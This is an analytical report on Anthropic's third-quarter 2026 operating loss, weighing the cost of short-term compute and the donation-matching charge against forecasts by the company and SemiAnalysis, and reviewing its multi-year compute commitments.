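Without the extra cost of short-term compute, Anthropic would probably have made a small operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 instead of losing $567 million. The extra cost would equal the whole loss if short-term compute cost about 13% more than long-term compute, and Anthropic says it costs "significantly more". But the donation-matching charge was also larger than the loss, and it appears to account for the whole fall in operating income from the second quarter.

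### How large the price difference has to be

The $5.0 billion was the ordinary cost of computing capacity that Anthropic rented for the quarter, although Deutscher calls it a "charge", a word that usually suggests a write-off. Only part of the $5.0 billion counts as extra, because Anthropic would also have paid for the same machines under a multi-year contract.

Suppose a machine costs $100 a day on a long contract and $150 a day on a short one. The premium is 50%, but the extra $50 is only a third of the $150 that the customer pays. In general, if short-term compute costs *m* times the long-term price, then:

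Extra cost = $5.0 billion × (1 − 1/*m*)

Anthropic has not published the premium. The table calculates the extra cost, and the operating result without it, for a range of possible premiums.

| Premium over the long-term price | Extra cost | Operating result without the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion | Loss of $0.11 billion |
| 13% | $0.58 billion | About zero |
| 25% | $1.00 billion | Profit of $0.43 billion |
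| 45% | $1.55 billion | Profit of $0.98 billion |
| 65% | $1.97 billion | Profit of $1.40 billion |
| 100% | $2.50 billion | Profit of $1.93 billion |

If Anthropic paid a 45% premium for short-term compute, the premium added about $1,541 million to its third-quarter costs. Operating income fell by the same amount from the second quarter, so without the premium Anthropic would have made about the same operating profit as in that quarter, $974 million.

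That threshold is probably too low, because Anthropic also seems to have bought at least $0.7 billion of short-term compute in the second quarter. If it paid the same premium then, the second quarter's accounts already included part of the extra cost, and only the $4.3 billion increase in short-term spending can explain the change. The premium would have to be about 56% for the extra cost to rise by $1,541 million.

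A modest premium for short-term compute explains why Anthropic made a loss rather than breaking even, but only a large one explains the whole drop from the second quarter's profit. Rijo makes the stronger claim, writing in a caption that short-term compute turned that profit into the third quarter's loss.

### The donation-matching program

Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares. They can pledge some of those shares to charity, and the company then gives shares of its own. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the plan documents filed with the S-1 set the match at three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for one for newer employees. About half of the staff take part.

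The three-for-one match dates from when Anthropic was a small company. In 2022, its job board advertised the match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Employees who joined from 2025 onward reportedly get the one-for-one match, on up to a quarter of their grant.

If an early employee gives 100 shares to charity, Anthropic gives 300 more. At the IPO price of $83, the company's 300 shares are worth $24,900. At $2.09, the lowest price at which Amazon's notes convert, they would have been worth $627. Anthropic made its most generous promises when its shares were cheap, and the rise in the share price has made both those promises and the convertible notes expensive.

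The charge is non-cash because Anthropic gives shares rather than money, but it is still an expense because the shares have value. The third quarter's charge diluted other shareholders only slightly. Canelakes reports that 846.8 million shares were 5% of the fully diluted total at the end of June, which makes the total about 16.9 billion. At $83 a share, a $2.0 billion charge equals about 24 million shares, or 0.14% of the company, by this report's calculation. Anthropic's valuation was lower in the summer, so the actual dilution was probably closer to 0.2%.

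US accounting rules generally require a company to record a gift as an expense when it makes the gift or promises it unconditionally. If the promise depends on a condition, such as the employee handing over the shares, the company waits until that condition is met. It is unclear which of these events led Anthropic to record so much between July and September.

The charge will probably recur. Canelakes cites an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching gifts at $95 a share. That is an average match of about 2.3 to 1, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-for-one rate. The $53 billion is about 27 times the third-quarter charge. Anthropic may have recorded some of it in earlier periods, but a tenth of the total in a single quarter would be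 a $5.3 billion charge.

The timing may depend partly on post-IPO restrictions on employees' shares. Canelakes reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If Anthropic records its match when employees hand over their shares, the largest charges could come after that. They would also rise and fall with the share price.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced in October, is a second possible source of charges. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each, into the fund. It owns the fund outright, so it has not yet given those shares to anyone else. It will presumably record an expense when the fund makes donations.

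### Was there a similar charge in the second quarter?

Anthropic probably recorded little or no donation-matching expense in the second quarter, judging by its adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and donation matching. *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, gives the adjusted figure as $2,235 million for the second quarter and $2,463 million for the third. Subtracting the operating results from these figures gives excluded costs of $1,261 million in the second quarter and $3,030 million in the third.

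The third-quarter total matches the breakdown in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), which is $1.07 billion of stock-based pay and $1.96 billion of charitable contributions (rounded to $2.0 billion in the filing).

The second-quarter split between stock-based pay and donation matching has to be estimated. Anthropic's personnel spending, which normally includes stock-based pay, was $146 million higher in the second quarter than in the third. If employees' cash pay did not fall between the quarters, stock-based pay must have been at least $146 million higher in the second quarter, which puts it at about $1.22 billion or more. Donation matching would then be at most about $50 million of the $1,261 million.

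Even if that estimate is wrong and the whole $1,261 million was for donations, the charge would still have risen by $700 million in the third quarter, which is more than the operating loss.

### What changed between the two quarters

Operating income fell by $1,541 million. Adjusted operating income rose by $228 million, but the charges that Anthropic leaves out of it rose by $1,769 million. By this comparison, the donation-matching charge accounts for the entire fall. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.39 billion, or 8.2% of revenue. The second quarter's margin was 8.4%, or slightly higher without any small donation charge that quarter may have included.

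Expensive compute may still have hurt profit. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, or nearly half, but adjusted profit grew by only $228 million, much less than a company would normally expect from that much sales growth. A fairer test compares the third quarter's results with what they would have been if every cost had grown in line with revenue.

| $ million | Second quarter | Scaled to third-quarter revenue* | Third quarter | Effect on profit* |
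|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | 16,956 | |
| Compute and infrastructure | 5,560* | 8,159 | 9,863 | −1,704 |
| Other costs, before the charges below | 3,760* | 5,517 | 4,630* | +887 |
| Adjusted operating income | 2,235 | 3,280 | 2,463 | −817 |
| Stock-based pay and donation matching | 1,261* | 1,850 | 3,030* | −1,180 |
| Operating result | 974 | 1,429 | −567 | −1,996 |

\* Calculated. The totals can differ by $1 million because of rounding.

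If Anthropic had kept its second-quarter operating margin, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The actual result was about $2.0 billion lower. Compute cost $1.7 billion more than if it had grown in line with revenue, and donation matching added up to $1.96 billion. Stock-based pay and other costs grew more slowly than revenue, which offset much of these increases.

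The increase in the donation charge is large enough in dollars to explain the whole fall in profit, but compute reduced profit relative to revenue almost as much as the donations did. Comparing costs with revenue is a better way to judge the business, because a growing company should not have to spend all its extra revenue on extra costs.

### How rounding affects the comparison

Many accounts of the quarter use Anthropic's rounded margins. Adjusted operating income was 19% of revenue in the second quarter, or about $2.2 billion, and 15% in the third, or about $2.5 billion. The charges excluded from adjusted operating income would then be about $1.2 billion and $3.1 billion. These estimates are close to the exact figures, but small errors matter more when calculating the change between quarters.

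The dollar figures give margins of 19.3% and 14.5%, a fall of 4.8 percentage points rather than the 4 points given by the rounded margins. At third-quarter revenue, that fall cost Anthropic $817 million, while a 4-point fall would have cost about $680 million. Based on the rounded margins alone, the cost could be from about $510 million to $850 million.

Rounding probably also explains why Deutscher reports a $300 million rise in adjusted operating income. The rounded figures rise from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the exact increase is $228 million.

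### What the accounts suggest about the premium

Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the fall in its adjusted margin primarily to short-term compute, so the premium can be roughly estimated from that fall. If the higher price had caused the whole $817 million effect, the premium would have been about 20%. If Anthropic was also already paying the same premium on $0.7 billion of short-term compute in the second quarter, the premium would have been about 26%.

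The true premium could be higher, because slower growth in other costs offset some of the effect of compute. Compute alone cost $1.7 billion more than it would have if it had stayed at its second-quarter share of revenue. A premium of about 52% would explain all of that increase. With the same allowance for the second quarter, the premium would have to be about 75%.

But higher compute prices may not explain all of it. Anthropic may also have used more compute for each dollar of revenue, for example by training more models, in which case a smaller premium on short-term compute would be consistent with the figures. The company's price cuts on its models also lowered revenue by about $600 million without reducing the cost of running the models.

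These calculations make a premium below 13% hard to believe, though they do not show exactly what it was. A company would be unlikely to describe a smaller difference as "significantly more", or to blame it for most of a fall of nearly 5 points in its margin. If the premium was 20% to 50%, Anthropic paid $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion extra, and would have made an operating profit of roughly $0.3 billion to $1.1 billion without that cost.

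It is much less certain that the premium exceeded 56%, the level at which short-term compute alone could explain the whole fall from the second quarter.

### Could Anthropic have avoided the extra cost?

The calculations so far assume that Anthropic could have had the same machines at the long-term price. Deutscher reports that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so to get that price for the third quarter of 2026, it would have had to sign contracts between about January and September 2025.

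Anthropic's revenue in that period was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion a quarter. At a premium of 50%, the capacity it rented for $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion on long contracts. Anthropic would have had to promise more than twice its quarterly revenue for this capacity alone, on top of the capacity it did order, and the premium was partly what it paid for not having taken that risk.

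Anthropic could also have bought no short-term compute. Without that $5.0 billion expense, its loss would have been a profit of $4.4 billion, but only if its revenue had stayed the same. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) points out that the more expensive capacity may serve customers who were ready to use a model before cheaper capacity was available.

In the first half, Anthropic needed 15 cents of compute to serve each dollar of sales. At a 50% premium, the same compute would cost roughly 22 cents on short-term machines. If just under a quarter of the $5.0 billion short-term bill went to serving customers whom Anthropic would otherwise have turned away, those customers paid about $5.0 billion, enough to cover the whole bill. The real break-even share is somewhat higher because Anthropic has other costs that rise with sales, such as cloud marketplace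 fees.

But Anthropic might not have had to turn customers away. At the first-half rate, its other compute would have been enough to serve every paying customer and leave about $2.4 billion for research and other uses, compared with an average of about $3.2 billion a quarter in the first half. In principle, Anthropic could have served all its customers and made a large profit by cutting back on research.

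The switch would have been harder in practice than in this calculation, because demand varies over the day and machines set up for training are not always in the right place or of the right type to answer customers' requests. Less research could also have meant weaker models and lower sales later. Even so, the loss came at least partly from the company's decision to expand research while compute was expensive, rather than from the need to meet customer demand.

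### Should the donation charge count?

The donation-matching charge makes the operating loss a poor guide to what it costs to provide Claude. Anthropic promised much of the match years ago, and the size of the charge depends on its share price and on when it records its gifts, not on how much customers use Claude.

The charity match is still a real cost to shareholders. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg presents it as the price they pay for a large transfer of wealth to charities. The match also helped Anthropic recruit employees, so it is similar to pay. If the company had offered higher salaries instead, the cost would have appeared in both its operating result and its adjusted result.

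There is an even stronger case for counting stock-based pay, and the expense is likely to grow. EconoTimes reports that at the end of September, Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion of expense for restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees who meet certain conditions. If Anthropic spread that amount evenly over four years, a common period for such awards, it would record about $2.0 billion a quarter before any new awards, nearly twice the third quarter's stock-based pay.

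Stock compensation expense may not be spread evenly across quarters. At many private companies, employees earn their stock units only after an IPO, and the company then records several years' worth of expense at once. If some of Anthropic's awards work this way, its fourth-quarter operating result could be much worse for reasons unrelated to compute.

Anthropic's owners therefore have good reason to use the operating loss, which includes these costs, but the adjusted margin, which excludes them, is more useful for judging the effect of short-term compute.

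### Several costs were each large enough to cause the loss

The operating loss was about 3% of Anthropic's operating expenses, so several items were each large enough to turn a profit into a loss. The donation-matching charge was about three and a half times the loss. The extra cost of short-term compute exceeded the loss if the premium was above 13%. The price reductions were also slightly larger than the loss, if they did not lead customers to buy more.

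There is no single correct percentage of the loss to assign to short-term compute. Anthropic would have made a profit without the donation charge, even with the same spending on compute. If the premium it paid for short-term compute was above 13%, it would also have made a profit without that premium, even with the donation charge.

If the premium on short-term compute was 25%, it cost Anthropic an extra $1.0 billion, compared with $1.96 billion for donation matching. Without these two costs, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $2.4 billion. Donation matching was the larger cost unless the premium was above roughly 65%, although the filing lists short-term compute first.

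## Did the results match the profit projections?

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit earlier than its 2025 forecasts implied, and its third-quarter loss did not contradict any of its known projections. In 2025 the company expected no full-year profit before 2028. In May 2026 it projected a profit of $559 million for the second quarter and warned that later quarters might not be profitable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, made the best-known forecast for the third quarter. It expected a profit of more than $1 billion, and whether it was right depends on which costs are included.

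### What Anthropic told investors in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic told investors it did not expect a full-year profit until at least 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges*. Stocktwits' *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Seen Turning Profitable Two Years Ahead Of OpenAI* cites a later Wall Street Journal report, based on internal documents, that Anthropic expected to break even for the first time in 2028, while OpenAI expected its first profit in 2030.

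It is unclear which measure of profit Anthropic meant. Stocktwits compares the 2028 date with OpenAI's forecast of its own operating losses, which suggests an operating measure. Fortune (2025) mentions the date alongside a forecast that Anthropic would spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025. The choice of measure matters because the company's operating loss that year was more than $8 billion.

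Anthropic also gave investors a cash flow forecast, which it revised within months. In November 2025, The Information (2025) reported that the company expected to take in more cash than it spent as soon as 2027, and to generate $17 billion of cash in 2028 on revenue of $70 billion. Early in 2026, Muppidi reported that Anthropic had pushed back the year it expected to start taking in more cash than it spent from 2027 to 2028. It had raised its revenue forecasts, to as much as $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027, but it expected the cost of training and running its models to grow even faster.

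Fortune reports a higher revenue figure for 2026, as much as $26 billion, which Anthropic gave investors in August 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Muppidi's account, in which $18 billion was a large increase on the previous summer's forecast. The $26 billion may have been a run rate for the end of 2026, which for a fast-growing company is much higher than the year's revenue.

### The May 2026 projection

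In May 2026, during the funding round that valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic told investors it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and operating income of $559 million. That would be its first quarterly operating profit. PYMNTS reports that the $559 million figure deducts the cost of training models but not stock-based pay. It was therefore closer to what Anthropic now calls adjusted operating income than to the operating income in its accounts.

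According to PYMNTS, the figures came with a warning that Anthropic might not stay profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on computing infrastructure. Smalera (2026) describes the warning slightly differently in *Anthropic's S-1*, writing that later quarters might not be profitable because compute commitments were coming due.

The projection was a weak test of Anthropic's ability to forecast. The Wall Street Journal published the figures on May 20, the 50th of the quarter's 91 days, according to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue*. A company raising money also has a reason to pick a number it is confident of beating, since its new investors will see the result within weeks.

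Smalera cites Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who argued that the projected profit came from favorable accounting for compute costs and not from a lasting margin. The S-1 answered part of this argument, since it showed that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter even after counting stock-based pay. Zitron's doubt that the margin would last was better supported. SpaceX's reduced fee in May and June temporarily lowered the cost of some of the quarter's compute, and Anthropic had an operating loss the next quarter.

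### SemiAnalysis's forecast for the third quarter

SemiAnalysis published its forecast on July 8 in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). Anthropic's accounts were still confidential, so SemiAnalysis estimated them from the bottom up, by product, price tier and type of customer. The authors thought Anthropic could become the first company worth $6 trillion. Only paying subscribers could see the detailed model, and neither the headline nor the free introduction specifies which measure of profit the forecast uses.

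SemiAnalysis's analysts made the profit measure fairly clear in a discussion later that month. According to the summary in *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (Fireside Alpha, 2026), they thought operating profit had turned positive in the second quarter on a basis that was "non-GAAP, ex stock comp", and that the third quarter "could clear $1 billion". That basis departs from standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and leaves out the expense of stock-based pay. The third-quarter figure presumably uses the same basis. "Could clear" is also more cautious than the original article's headline.

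According to the same summary, the forecast assumed, among other things, that more than 80% of Anthropic's annualized revenue came from selling access to its models through its API, the interface that developers' software uses to call them. The forecast also assumed a gross margin of at least 85% on those sales, meaning that serving a customer who paid $100 would cost Anthropic at most $15.

The mix of sales matters because heavy subscribers are much less profitable. SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 monthly plan came with usage worth about $8,000 at API prices. If serving that usage costs 15% of the API price, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs Anthropic $1,200 a month, and Anthropic avoids a loss only if the subscriber uses a sixth of the allowance or less. Fireside Alpha puts the break-even point at 5.7% to 10% of the allowance for the top plans of Anthropic and OpenAI, which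 implies that serving these customers costs more than 15% of the API price.

Anthropic's filings later showed that both assumptions were about right. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and serving customers cost about 15 cents in compute per dollar of revenue in the first half. The margin comparison is only approximate, because the 15 cents covers subscriptions as well as API sales and leaves out any non-compute costs of serving customers.

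The economist DeLong (2026), in *(SEMI-)CROSSPOST*, tried to reconstruct the rest of SemiAnalysis's reasoning from its public articles. In this reconstruction, the gross margin on running models had risen from about 38% to more than 70% within a year. New chips produced 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation and cost about 70% more to own and run, which works out to roughly a tenth to an eighteenth of the previous cost per token. Customers were also moving to more expensive models. DeLong then applied a 10% operating margin to quarterly revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion, which gives a profit of $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion.

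That revenue figure was too low for the third quarter, because Anthropic had already reached it in the second. The 10% margin was DeLong's guess, and SemiAnalysis may have used different numbers.

DeLong also reports that SemiAnalysis expected chips and electricity to remain scarce until at least 2027, which would let Anthropic keep its prices high. But Anthropic buys compute in the same market, so scarcity raises its costs too. DeLong nearly identified this problem by asking whether cloud providers and chipmakers would raise prices enough to reduce AI companies' profit margins.

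### Preliminary results in August and October

Anthropic gave investors two more sets of figures before it published its accounts. Both covered quarters that had already ended, so they were preliminary results rather than projections.

In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* on documents that the company was showing to prospective investors before the IPO. The documents put second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion and described adjusted operating income as positive. The article gives no dollar figure for the profit and cautions that the numbers could still change. The first-quarter revenue figure had changed slightly, from $4.8 billion in press reports in May to $4.73 billion by August.

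On October 14, Anthropic held an event for potential investors at its San Francisco headquarters. Dina (2026) writes in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company announced third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted profit and positive cash flow. The press accounts don't include a figure for the profit or explain which costs the adjusted measure left out. Reuters reported that attendees left optimistic about the company's path to profit.

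All of this was accurate, but a reader of the October coverage could not have known that the quarter would show an operating loss, because the adjusted figure excluded about $3 billion of costs. The first public version of the S-1, published on October 26, did not show the loss either, because its accounts stopped at June 30. For the next week, the most recent quarter in Anthropic's published accounts was the only profitable one it had ever had. On October 29, four days before Anthropic published the loss, Williams (2026) cited that first operating profit in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* and called the slowdown in revenue growth the biggest open question about the company's finances.

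### How the forecasts compare with the results

The table lists each forecast or preliminary figure with the result on the closest matching measure and with the operating result from the accounts.

| Date | Source and audience | Profit expected or reported | Result on the closest measure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic, to investors | No full-year profit before 2028 (measure unclear) | Not yet known | Loss of $1,260 million in the first nine months of 2026 |
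| November 2025 | Anthropic, to investors | Positive cash flow as soon as 2027 | $6.6 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026 | |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, in internal or investor forecasts | Positive cash flow in 2028 | As above | |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, to investors in a funding round | $559 million for Q2, before stock-based pay | $2,235 million | Profit of $974 million |
| July 2026 | SemiAnalysis, to subscribers | More than $1 billion for Q3, before stock-based pay | $2,463 million, or about $500 million* after donation matching | Loss of $567 million |
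| August 2026 | Anthropic, to prospective IPO investors | Positive adjusted operating income for Q2 | $2,235 million | Profit of $974 million |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, to prospective IPO investors | Adjusted profit for Q3 | $2,463 million | Loss of $567 million |

\* Calculated.

Anthropic's operating income was $415 million above the $559 million it projected in May. This understates the difference because operating income deducts stock-based pay, which the projection excluded. Adjusted operating income, which also excludes stock-based pay, is a better match. It was four times the projection, or $1,676 million above it. Adjusted operating income also leaves out donation matching, which the projection may have counted as an expense, but Anthropic probably recorded little of that expense in the second quarter.

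Higher revenue accounts for less than half of the $1,676 million. Revenue was about $0.7 billion more than projected. Anthropic had also expected to spend 56 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, or about $6.1 billion, and it actually spent $5.6 billion. Its other costs, before stock-based pay and donations, were about $0.5 billion lower than the projection implies. (These are calculations, and they assume that the May figures defined compute in the same way as the S-1. The first-quarter ratio reported in May closely matches the one in the filings, so they probably did.)

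Anthropic's sales were higher than it expected and its compute spending was lower, which is odd. Its projection may have been cautious, or some of the capacity it had planned to use may have arrived late. A late delivery would fit the shortage that spring and would have moved some of the cost into the third quarter.

### Was SemiAnalysis right?

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, so SemiAnalysis's forecast of a profit was wrong if profit means operating income. If it means adjusted operating income, which was $2,463 million, SemiAnalysis correctly predicted a profit but greatly underestimated it.

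But the measure that SemiAnalysis's analysts described falls between the two. It excludes stock-based pay, and the summary of their discussion does not mention charitable donations. Adding back only the $1.07 billion of stock-based pay turns the operating loss into a profit of about $500 million, half of what SemiAnalysis forecast. Read literally, the forecast was wrong, and the donation-matching charge accounts for the entire shortfall.

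The adjusted figure is still the fairer test, because SemiAnalysis built its forecast from sales, prices and the cost of serving customers, and an outsider had little chance of predicting when Anthropic would record a large gift of shares. The firm was right that Anthropic would earn more than $1 billion before such charges, even with the extra cost of short-term compute. However, the forecast was easy to meet, since any adjusted profit above $1 billion would have matched it, and it did not anticipate an operating loss.

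DeLong's version was too low on both revenue and margin. At a 10% margin, replacing the midpoint of DeLong's revenue range with actual revenue adds about $0.5 billion to the profit. Using the actual adjusted margin of 14.5% instead of 10% adds nearly $0.8 billion more.

### Did Anthropic become profitable earlier than it forecast?

Anthropic had a profitable quarter about a year and a half before the start of 2028, but the 2025 forecast was for a full year of profit. Whether 2026 will be a profitable year depends on how profit is measured.

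To make an operating profit for 2026, Anthropic would have to earn more than $1,260 million in the fourth quarter, more than it has earned in any quarter so far. A large expense for employees' stock could easily prevent that. On the adjusted measure, a profitable year is almost certain. The adjustments only remove costs, so the adjusted loss in the first quarter cannot have been larger than the operating loss of $1,667 million. Anthropic's adjusted profit over the first nine months was therefore at least $3.0 billion (a calculation), and only a very bad fourth quarter could turn that into a loss for the year.

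The cash-flow forecasts also look too pessimistic. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. But operating cash flow excludes spending on equipment, which companies often deduct before they call themselves cash-flow positive, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the forecasts were too pessimistic.

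These forecasts were wrong mostly because Anthropic underestimated its sales. Early in 2026 it expected at most $18 billion in revenue that year. By the end of September it had already taken in $33.2 billion. It had also expected costs to grow faster than revenue, but over the year to the third quarter revenue grew much faster than compute spending.

Anthropic became profitable early because its sales were much higher than it had projected. The same underestimate probably led it to order too little compute in advance, contributing to its need for $5.0 billion of short-term compute.

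### Did Anthropic warn investors about the loss?

The third-quarter loss is consistent with Anthropic's warning to investors in May that its profit might not last. The reason it gave also fits what happened. The largest known cause of the quarter's jump in compute spending was the SpaceX contract. Anthropic had signed that contract before the warning, knowing that the reduced fee would end in June.

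The warning deserves only limited credit, though. Anthropic said that profits might not continue, which would have been true whether or not it made money in the third quarter. Published accounts of the warning also don't mention donation matching, without which Anthropic would have had no operating loss.

Anthropic presumably based its warning of a return to losses on the same measure as the projection, which excludes stock-based pay. On that measure, the third quarter was profitable, even with donation matching included. Anthropic made a loss only on the stricter measure in its accounts.

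### Projections that Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic does not appear to have published a profit projection for the third quarter, and press coverage from before November 2 contains no such figure. In October, after the quarter had ended, the company gave investors an adjusted result for it. There is also no known company profit projection for the fourth quarter or for 2026 as a whole. The closest is the May warning about the full year, which contained no number.

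Companies about to go public usually leave profit forecasts out of their prospectuses, because the US law that protects listed companies from many lawsuits over wrong forecasts does not cover IPOs. The amended S-1 did have a space for one early indication of fourth-quarter sales, Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October, but Rijo reports that the space was still blank on November 2.

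## Will multi-year contracts make compute cheaper for Anthropic?

Multi-year contracts will probably lower the price Anthropic pays for each unit of compute, but not by much before late 2027. Until then, its spending on short-term compute is likely to rise. The contracts also leave Anthropic with bills it cannot easily reduce, so the lower price saves money only if Anthropic uses most of the capacity. By November 2, it had promised suppliers and landlords about $895.4 billion.

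### How Anthropic Direct works

Anthropic Direct is the company's plan to lease chips itself and put them in data centers that serve only Anthropic. A cloud provider normally supplies the building, chips and staff as a package and charges a profit margin on all of it, but Anthropic wants to arrange each part separately.

Anthropic will own very little of this infrastructure. Forlini reports that partners will find the sites and the power, provide the buildings and run them. One partner is Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) announced in August. Funds run by Macquarie, an Australian asset manager, will own Theseus together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Theseus will develop data centers, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic. Another partner is Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's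 IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Anthropic leases Google's AI chips (TPUs) for five years, at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Much of the money to buy the chips comes from lenders. The news site Forkast describes $71 billion of debt arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Companies set up for the purpose borrow the money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. For about $30 billion of the debt, Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value. Lenders can therefore rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's, which should lower the interest rate and the rent.

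Tully reports that Anthropic will buy some chips outright, but it had hardly started by June. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

The power contracts last longest and could outlast four generations of leased chips. According to Global Data Center Hub, some run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Some sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost.

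Anthropic commits to the buildings first and the chips later. Cape Fear Advisors quote the filing as saying that Anthropic defers the chip commitments "until our specific compute needs are more certain". If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic then pays much less for unused capacity. 22V Research (2026) estimates that a building with power but no chips costs about $2 million a year per megawatt, while recent deals for complete computing capacity cost about $16 million.

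The filing describes the plan as a way to "backfill" short-term compute with cheaper leased machines as they become available.

### The $895.4 billion of commitments

The $895.4 billion covers purchase agreements and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after September 30 and some that have not yet started. Nearly all of it is for compute and related infrastructure. The yearly averages in the table are calculated from the schedule in EconoTimes.

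| Period | Payments | Average per year* |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion* | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion* | $30 billion |

\* Calculated. Anthropic expects to pay "substantially all" of the last amount by 2045.

The first two rows add up to the $447.5 billion that Anthropic expects to owe by the end of 2030. On November 10, a further amendment to the filing raised the figures slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a new total of $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

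The total excludes contracts worth another $150 billion to $175 billion because they do not set a fixed dollar amount. Most of that amount appears to be for Google TPUs between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including these contracts, the commitments exceed $1 trillion.

Reporters covering the October filing gave lower totals, from $542 billion to $750 billion. Anthropic had left the overall figure blank, so they added up different lists of contracts.

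The next table shows the main suppliers. The terms for the three big clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The amounts for Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda come from Parekh's description of an October draft of the filing and may have changed since. Nscale and Lambda are newer companies that specialize in renting out AI computing.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
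|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon; pays the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only after a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Yes, from 2027, with 90 days' notice |
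| Broadcom | More than $160 billion | Five-year chip leases | |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | | Part lapses if Lambda cannot lease a building |

The Broadcom amount is higher than the $125.2 billion of chip rent above, perhaps because the rent figure leaves out interest. The amounts in the table add up to about $640 billion. The rest is presumably for buildings, power and smaller suppliers.

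The total is growing quickly. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not started rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion six months later. Rijo noticed that the minimum for Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the filing.

### How much does Anthropic owe even if it doesn't use the capacity?

Anthropic has not published a single figure for this, but the available numbers suggest something between $441 billion and $682 billion.

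The lower figure comes from Tully, who counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that 70% of that value was non-cancellable. The higher figure is the $895.4 billion minus $213.8 billion in arrangements that one side can end or that start only if certain conditions are met. Anthropic might still owe less than the higher figure, since it would not have to pay Microsoft for machines that never arrive.

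Anthropic's near-term payments are much firmer than its later ones. Only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is conditional or open to termination. Cape Fear Advisors put the part of that total from longer-term commitments at $45.8 billion. The remaining $19.7 billion is presumably for SpaceX, and it falls within the $16 billion to $22 billion that Anthropic will owe SpaceX before the earliest exit dates. The $69.8 billion therefore seems to exclude what Anthropic would pay SpaceX if it stayed longer. Staying from June through September 2027 would add about $12 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

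### When could cheaper capacity replace short-term compute?

Parekh, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The first Anthropic Direct data center opened in 2026, and the leases signed by June start between 2026 and 2028.

But short-term compute is growing too. Starting in December, payments to SpaceX, which probably supplies most of it, will rise to about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter amount. If all of that counts as short-term and costs 45% more than long-term compute, the extra cost will rise from about $1.5 billion a quarter to $2.9 billion. Anthropic's revenue may well grow enough to cover this, but the contracts it has signed will not eliminate the premium in the next two or three quarters.

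Anthropic could give notice to SpaceX from January 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX's capacity to be the first that Anthropic gives up, because the contract costs more per month than any other and is the easiest to leave. But Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional commitments after September 2027, so the capacity they cover will mostly arrive well after the first chance to leave SpaceX.

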